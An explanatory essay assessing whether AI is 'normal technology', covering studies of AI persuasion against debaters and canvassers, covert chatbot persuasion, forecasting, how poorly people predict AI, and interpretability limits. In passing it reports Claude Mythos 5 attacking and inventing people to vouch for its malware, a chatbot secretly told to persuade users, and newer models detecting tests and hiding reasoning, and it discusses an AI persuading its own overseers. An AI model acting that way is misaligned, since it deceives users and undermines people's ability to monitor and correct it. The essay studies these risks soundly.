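The reference to self-interest makes the second prediction much narrower. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that many persuasion tests require no sacrifice from the subjects, because researchers only ask them whether they now believe a claim. In others the sacrifice is small, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. They argued that such tests don't show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

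The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which quotes these passages, replies that a limit on human ability can be mistaken for a limit that also applies to AI. Human accuracy at predicting the shapes of proteins had stalled at about 40 per cent for reasons other than speed, yet the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sorts the limits on human ability into computational ones, as in chess, intrinsic ones, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. His thesis is that most tasks aren't like chess. Whether AI can surpass people at persuasion therefore depends on which kind of limit holds people back.

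### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers subtracted that group's change in agreement from the persuaded groups' change.

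| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 plus a bonus for each conversation. AI still moved opinion by about 13 points, more than 1.5 times as much as they did. The best individual human, a coached debater, moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various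 groups of human persuaders.

In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The firm had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 7, a ratio of just over three to one. The canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is much less certain than the gap. The canvassers were also limited to typing, without the facial expressions and tone of voice a fundraiser can use on a doorstep.

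These results weaken the reason behind the prediction more than the prediction itself. If trained people were already near the limit of persuasion, AI should not have beaten champion debaters by this much. But people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted in advance tests like giving away part of a £1 bonus. A strict test would compare how well AI and trained humans persuade people to do something that harms them, and few ethics committees would approve it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites suicides linked to chatbots. Those cases raise serious concern about what chatbots can do to vulnerable people, but they don't compare chatbots with trained human persuaders.

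### Information or insight

AI might win because it understands the person it is talking to, or because it can write more text, faster. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took under a second.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by coaching the humans and restricting the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place at any point. The coaching increased their persuasive effect by only about 1 point, which could be chance. When the researchers also made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to about 55 words, its estimated lead over the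 coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

At full speed the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and about 12 under the restrictions. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims explained only 75 per cent, so accuracy doesn't seem to have been what made the groups persuasive. People could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

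Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a long list may look like a strong case, or making more claims may raise the chance of hitting on the one argument the listener cares about. In that last case, a persuader could make up for a lack of insight into the listener by making more claims. The table below illustrates this with numbers of claims close to the real ones and invented probabilities that a claim works.

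| Persuader | Claims made | Chance that each claim works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at full speed | 37 | 5% | 85% |
| AI at human speed | 12 | 5% | 46% |
| Coached debater | 5 | 12% | 47% |

Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6, or 54 per cent, which implies that they made about five claims after coaching. They did as well as the slowed AI, which made 12. The debaters may have been better at choosing claims that suited the listener, or they may have relied more on values and logic, which a count of checkable facts leaves out.

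Other evidence also suggests that tailoring matters less than one might expect. Argyle et al. (2025) compared four kinds of AI persuasion and found no evidence that fitting the message to the person, or letting the person discuss it with the AI, worked much better than a single generic message. An AI could persuade people with a generic message without understanding why it works.

At human speed, the AI still matched debaters who had done about 16 hours of paid research and several hours of practice. Few people could do that, which suggests the AI has some insight, but the experiment doesn't show that it has more than the debaters. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than the headline result does, since they had made an exception for tasks where speed decides the outcome, and persuasion by text message turns out to be one. The exception is a large one, though, because nobody makes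 the AI wait 92 seconds outside an experiment.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The people in those experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can change people's political views while they use it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and the other usual features, and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

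One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
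|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 17 to 25 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. The covert effect was barely detectable on that finer scale, but the true change in support, estimated at 1 point, could easily be zero.

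The obvious explanation is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economics stories and suggested questions to the site. But a short calculation shows that this explains only part of the difference:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

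The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those reached, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The open conversation's overall effect was therefore about ten times as large, and how rarely people heard the argument under the secret instructions explains only a factor of two, leaving a factor of five due to something else.

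Some of the rest is the size of the dose. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing matters as well, and it makes the contrast of 21 to 1 look starker than it should. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas someone in the covert group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. For people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was about 0.14, twice as large. (People weren't assigned at random to have a recent opening, so this is only suggestive.)

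In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of their participants, typically ten months after the conversation, and found that most of the persuasive effect had faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

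People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and to say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. If a company made its chatbot persuade more aggressively, users and outside auditors would be more likely to notice.

The experiment may overstate or understate the danger. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, so they expect opinions to shift less in a heated election. But they told the chatbot to be subtle, and they changed only its instructions. A determined company could train a model specifically to persuade, or have it draw on slanted sources.

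### Getting people to listen

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments ensure that people receive the message and measure whether they accept it. AI is clearly good at getting people to accept a message. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), for example, seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

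The economics blogger Karthik Tadepalli argues that AI fails at the first step. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), he looked for signs of superhuman persuasion in the US midterm elections and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and admitted that the advertisements had not been very effective. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 per cent replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

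At those response rates, a campaign that texted a million voters would get about 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. If those conversations moved support by 21 points, as the open conversation about basic income did, they would win over 360 to 710 people. If the effect then faded as much as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, only about 50 to 100 of them would still be persuaded after ten months. These estimates are probably too high, because a vote is harder to change than an opinion on basic income. Because the effect fades, a campaign would want to send its messages just before polling day.

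Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. The failure of an AI-generated advertisement is weak evidence about conversation, which is what proved powerful in the experiments. Polls can be wrong for many reasons besides persuasion. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, in which none of the five operations had gained a real audience. But those operations used models that are now years old, and the report could not include operations that nobody detected.

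The low response rates might also improve if people increasingly start the conversation themselves, though at present they rarely do so about voting. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. They acknowledge, however, that a small effect could matter in a close election.

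A better reply is that the most important danger here lies outside elections. Voters can ignore a text message, but engineers who supervise an AI system and officials who rely on its advice have to read what it writes. The system would need to persuade only a few people, perhaps only for an afternoon, so low response rates and fading effects would offer little protection. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility for people who audit AI systems. No experiment described here tested it, and an auditor who expects manipulation may be much harder to persuade than a volunteer with no stake in the subject.

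Outside politics, the AI Security Institute mentions reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies. This is deception, which Simon (2026) distinguishes from persuasion in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, because persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Employers are already looking for applicants, so the deceiver doesn't have to get their attention first.

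### Forecasting world events

The other half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is easier to test, because forecasters can answer the same questions and wait for the results. One common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on one leaderboard in October 2025, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. That is roughly the difference between a forecaster who is right 89 per cent of the time and one who is right 91 per cent of the time, if each states exactly that level of confidence in every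 forecast. AI had already overtaken the typical member of the public.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular cups in which bots compete with people. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists one bot's place in each of three cups.

| Cup | Model behind the bot | Place in the whole field | Place among those who answered over 75% of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
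| Autumn 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

The bots' overall rankings overstate how well they did. Everyone who finished ahead of them had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and among people who answered that many, the bots always ranked in the lower half.

AI was still behind the best human forecasters in these results, which stop in spring 2026. But newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a Forecasting Research Institute estimate that the gap to superforecasters was only about a year of progress at recent rates. Narayanan and Kapoor were predicting what AI will be able to do, so a gap that was closing this quickly is poor support for their prediction.

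AI would stop improving at forecasting if it reached the limit of what anyone can predict. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives sport as an example of such a limit. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a contest with a known result, so even a perfect analyst could not do much better than a good one. Forecasting scores alone can't show where the limit is. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that the share of questions a forecaster gets right depends on how hard the questions are, so forecasters can only be ranked against one another. If newer models draw level with the best people and stay there for several years, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation will look more plausible. If the models pull ahead, that will show that the best people had not reached the limit.

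Even a clear win for AI would be only partial evidence that it understands people. An election depends on the choices of millions of voters, but a forecaster can predict the result fairly well from polls and past results. The answers to many questions about world events depend on procedures, deadlines or how often similar things have happened. Events also don't react to a forecast on a website, as an opponent would.

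Forecasting what a crowd will choose is a slightly closer test of whether AI understands people. *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, from the University of Michigan, describes a tournament in which language models and 346 managers predicted which of 30 live crowdfunding projects would raise the most money. The models compared every pair of projects in both orders, for 870 comparisons in all. The projects started after the models' training ended, so the models could not have read the results. The models predicted better than the managers, though a model could do this without knowing why any particular backer paid.

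### Narayanan and Kapoor's later position

In September 2025, before Hackenburg and colleagues ran their four experiments, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The new version depends much less on the two predictions. They now say its core is the long chain of causes between what AI can do and what happens to society, "not any of the specific impacts that it might or might not have". They argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving itself. They also wrote that the AI manipulation of elections that many people had thought imminent had not materialised.

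The persuasion results fit the restated thesis well. AI became better than champion debaters at changing opinions, yet a chatbot barely changed its users' opinions over eight weeks, mostly because of how people use chatbots. But Narayanan and Kapoor had offered their original predictions as a way to "tell us whether or not AI is behaving like normal technology". If AI goes on to beat teams of professional forecasters, that would refute the claim that people were already near the limit, though the restated thesis could survive.

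## How well people understand and predict AI systems

An AI that can out-argue people or predict their choices has less of an advantage in a conflict if they can also predict what it will do. Most people predict AI systems badly, largely because they expect an AI to behave like a person. An AI's developers can study it far more closely than it can study them, but they still can't explain most of what it does.

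### Guessing from one answer to the next

People tend to judge an AI model as they would a new colleague, by watching how it handles a few tasks and guessing how it will handle others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how a model had answered another, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task, from arithmetic to law.

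For most random pairs of questions, people saw no connection and kept their estimate of how well the model would do. When they did revise it, they seemed to reason as a teacher might about a pupil. They doubted the model on harder questions after it got an easy one wrong, but learned little from seeing it get an easy one right.

A pupil who can do a hard task can usually do the easier ones it builds on. This was not true of the largest version of Llama 2, which calculated an economic quantity correctly but got basic arithmetic wrong. It kept track of football players as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identically worded problem. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly, but could not pick out which of two short stories described a clearly wrong act.

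Because of gaps like these, a more capable model can do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable calculus. A user who tries both might correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly assume that the second can do any maths. If the user gives the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong. The user gives the first model only arithmetic, so it gets everything right.

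Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, using a small language model trained on the survey to stand in for people. People's expectations matched GPT-4 best of the eight when mistakes and right answers carried equal weight, but worst when mistakes carried 99 times the weight of right answers. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can create false confidence.

The differences behind that conclusion are tiny. Because mistakes are weighted so heavily, the score mostly reflects how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. They gave GPT-4 about a 62 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly and Alpaca, a far weaker model, about 61 per cent. The bigger problem is that both figures are high. Seeing one answer told people almost nothing about where either model would fail.

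People seem to judge other people's abilities better than those of language models. In a small follow-up with chemistry questions and logic puzzles, their confidence matched human performance more closely than model performance, though the human answers came from only 15 people. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), suggests a reason, because people in it expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they didn't.

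Models have improved greatly since then, but their abilities are still uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that a small change in phrasing can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake, and that users can't see the weak spots in advance. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that models lack some of the mental abilities behind human performance, so our intuitions about how their behaviour carries over between tasks are "dramatically off the mark". Asking a model where it will fail doesn't solve this, because every model Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its own success.

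*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes a more promising approach, which is to measure abilities such as memory and reasoning separately and compare them with what a job demands. A manager would then not have to guess how well a model will do one task from how well it did another. The method depends on finding a list of abilities that determines how a model performs.

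### Expecting an AI to choose as people would

Many decisions have no right answer, so predicting what a model will do can mean predicting its preferences as well as its accuracy. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 Americans make nine economic choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user, with a bonus for accurate predictions. Later, another 300 people predicted the average choices of other participants instead.

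| Decision | People's average choice | What people expected of GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice | Error when predicting other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 1 point |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 4 |
| Tokens bet on a gamble, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess (0–100) | 51 | 49 | 24 | 1 |

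In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. GPT-4o nearly always refused. But it was much more generous than people when it gave tokens away, so nobody could have predicted both results just by assuming that AI is kinder or more selfish than people.

In eight of the nine problems, the average prediction moved only 8 to 20 per cent of the way from the typical human choice to GPT-4o's actual choice. For the gamble in the table, it moved in the wrong direction. People who had used AI more did no better.

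People seemed to start from their own preferences. Those who gave more tokens away expected GPT-4o to give more away too. They relied on their own preferences about as much when predicting other people, which worked because other people are fairly similar to them, but it led to bad predictions of AI.

GPT-4o is an old model, and He and colleagues had it answer without reasoning first. They acknowledge that later models may make choices closer to what people expect. Participants also could not try the model on similar problems beforehand, so the experiment measured their intuitions rather than what a careful person could learn from a few hours of testing.

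A better AI can leave users worse off if they overestimate how closely it shares their preferences. He and colleagues show this with a model in which the loss from a decision is the square of its error. In an example with invented numbers, a user who decides alone loses 1 point on average, investigating properly would take too long, and the user anticipates only half of the AI's error.

| AI's error | Error the user expects | Loss the user expects | What the user does | Actual loss |
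|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | Decides alone | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Lets the AI decide | 3.61 |

The improved AI looks just good enough to trust, so the user trusts it and loses more than three times as much.

### Explanations and confidence

A model can explain its answers, which ought to make it easier to predict. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict the model's answer to a related question. The volunteers then predicted again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

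| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Guessing would be right half the time. Hong and Roth count the 2-point gain as an improvement, but it is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be luck. Confidence rose much more. Explanations that make people more confident without making them much more accurate could do harm, because people who feel sure have less reason to check.

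Accuracy depended heavily on the follow-up question. When it made a small change, such as replacing "all" with "some", people were right 82 per cent of the time without an explanation. When it reversed an assumption in the first question, such as by replacing a king with a president, they were right 36 per cent of the time, worse than a coin toss. Explanations raised this to only 40 per cent, probably because they seldom covered the condition that had changed.

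Better explanations may be hard to train. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used other AI models instead of human readers, and a model's original explanations did not help them predict its behaviour. After researchers trained the model to explain itself, its explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in a model's answers was a poorer guide to accuracy than the model's own confidence. The gap shrank when the wording of the explanation reflected how confident the model was. A company could therefore reduce misplaced trust by having its chatbot express doubt when the model's confidence is low, though this works only if that confidence is reasonably accurate.

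AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study in which the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44 to 3 per cent when people had AI advice, and their accuracy fell from 27 to 9 per cent.

### Fluent language and fixed opinions

People expect AI to resemble them partly because it uses language fluently. Macrine (2026) argues that throughout human evolution, only living creatures with bodies to protect could hold a conversation, so the brain treats conversation as a sign of such a creature. This would explain why people describe chatbots as wanting or understanding things even when they believe chatbots have no mind.

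Macrine offers a theory and no experiment, but the theory makes the testable prediction that people's reactions depend on how fluent and responsive a system is, and hardly at all on what they believe about it. If so, warning people that a chatbot isn't human will do little good, and designers would have to change how it presents itself. Macrine assumes that present systems have no inner life, but the practical danger doesn't depend on this, because an AI could have a mind and still be very unlike a person.

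*Position* (2024), a critique of claims about human-level AI, argues that people use their own experience as a template for understanding technology whose inner workings they can't see, and that AI experts are tempted to do the same.

People can also misjudge AI by treating it as less flexible than a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the participant's view. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

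In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many thought that it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its developers had fixed its position in advance. They were wrong about chatbots in general, whose stated views are often easy to change within a conversation, but nearly right about these studies, where the instructions fixed the model's side of the argument. Participants who saw no point in arguing still gave up some protection against being persuaded, because arguing back makes people think of reasons for their own view even when the opponent will never give way.

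This effect probably doesn't explain why AI out-persuaded debaters and canvassers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, since nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI. If anything, it suggests that an openly labelled AI could have done better. But few people care deeply about when to exercise, and they might argue harder with an AI about abortion or their own job.

### Forecasts of AI progress

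People preparing for a future AI have to predict a system that doesn't exist yet, and they have a poor record of doing so. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
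| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time | End of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
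| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The researchers made their maths forecast in December 2024, less than two years before the event, and were wrong by about 28 years. Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most but still far too low.

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, was one of the more accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace it described.

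Superforecasters earned their name by predicting events such as elections, where it is usually accurate to assume that things will continue much as before. That assumption also worked for the economy, since most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on jobs or economic output by now. It failed when they predicted the progress of AI itself, which was speeding up.

Todd blames some of the error on arithmetic. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 2 to 4 per cent in six months. A forecaster who expects another 2 points every six months will predict a score of 10 per cent two years after the first test, while one who expects the score to keep doubling will predict 32 per cent. Early results fit both forecasts, but growth on several tests has been closer to doubling.

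Progress sped up after 2024, and anyone who failed to foresee that would have guessed too low on nearly every measure of ability at once, so these misses are not independent evidence of bad judgement. Todd's comparison also covers only about 18 months, and an unexpected slowdown could make the same people look too optimistic. The errors still matter, because governments and companies that expect an ability in the 2050s will not have prepared for it in 2026.

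### What developers can do that an AI can't

The case that people understand AI better than it understands them rests on how freely they can experiment on it. A developer can copy a model, which has no memory of earlier runs unless someone supplies one, and put it in the same situation a thousand times, then change one detail and run it again. The AI Security Institute used this method when it replayed Claude Mythos 5's attack. Neither a psychologist nor an AI can return a person to the moment before a decision.

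A developer can predict how a model will respond to a request, without understanding the model, by making the same request to a copy. For common behaviour, this is likely to be more accurate than any theory of human behaviour.

Testing works much less well for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 100 runs, a developer who runs it 1,000 times is almost certain to see it. If the model does so once in 10,000 runs, the developer has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. At that rate, a model that handled a million tasks a day would do it about 100 times a day.

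The developer also has to think of the right situation to test. *Using profiles of cognitive capability* warns that pre-release tests often fail to predict how AI performs in real use. Nobody at the institute had planned to test whether Mythos 5 would invent people to vouch for its malware, and they found out only after it did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that even an engineer who knew everything about a model's design and training data might be unable to predict how it would respond in different situations.

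An AI has a weaker version of the same advantage over people. It can't rerun one person, but a chatbot with millions of users could try two approaches on similar groups and keep the one that worked better. Most people also lack the access that a developer has to its AI. A user can repeat a question, but a company negotiating against another firm's AI can't copy that AI or look inside it.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

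Developers can also study a model's internal computations, which is called interpretability research. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers used it to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59. They built a simplified copy of the model from parts that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6, and traced which parts influenced the answer.

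Researchers found that a model added two numbers, one ending in 6 and the other in 9, by running two calculations in parallel. One estimated the approximate sum, and the other worked out only its last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The model then combined the two results.

This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the first calculation puts the sum between 88 and 97, and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. The estimate can be off by several units without making the answer wrong, and the model never has to carry a 1 from one column to the next.

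When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, while its own way of adding developed separately in training. The model may have had no way to report what it had done, so its explanation wasn't necessarily a lie.

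The example supports the access argument well. The researchers found out something about the model that nobody could have learned from its answers, including its descriptions of its own reasoning. People also give mistaken accounts of their own thinking, but no AI can trace a person's arithmetic step by step to check them.

### How much interpretability explains

Adding two numbers is a very small part of what a model does. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Even then, it captured only part of the computation, and people needed hours to understand what the model did with a prompt of a few dozen words. The method also studies a simplified copy of the model, which can differ from the original, so an explanation of the copy may not be true of the model.

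Long tasks make this much harder. If 50 words took two hours, the 100,000 words an agent might produce on a big project would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. AI could do much of that work faster, but people would then rely on one AI to explain another.

As of 2026, researchers have no accepted way to measure how much of a model's behaviour they can explain. The investigation of Mythos 5 suggests that they can still explain only a little of the behaviour that matters most, because the conclusions rested mainly on replays and on what the model wrote.

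An explanation of one model may also be out of date by the next release. Researchers can use the same tracing method on a new model, but training changes the weights, so they have to check whether the new model still adds numbers in the same way. Behaviour can also change abruptly. Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in the kind of simulated challenge where Mythos 5 usually had, and GPT-5 called far more exam questions easy than GPT-4.1 did. Predictions of these behaviours based on the older models would have been badly wrong.

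Human psychology changes far more slowly than AI systems do, so what an AI learns about people stays useful for longer. Sotala expected human knowledge of AI to become outdated once digital minds could modify themselves, but ordinary product releases already make it outdated. Newer models also suspect more often that they are being tested and do more of their reasoning where people can't see it, which makes it harder to predict from tests how they will behave in real use.
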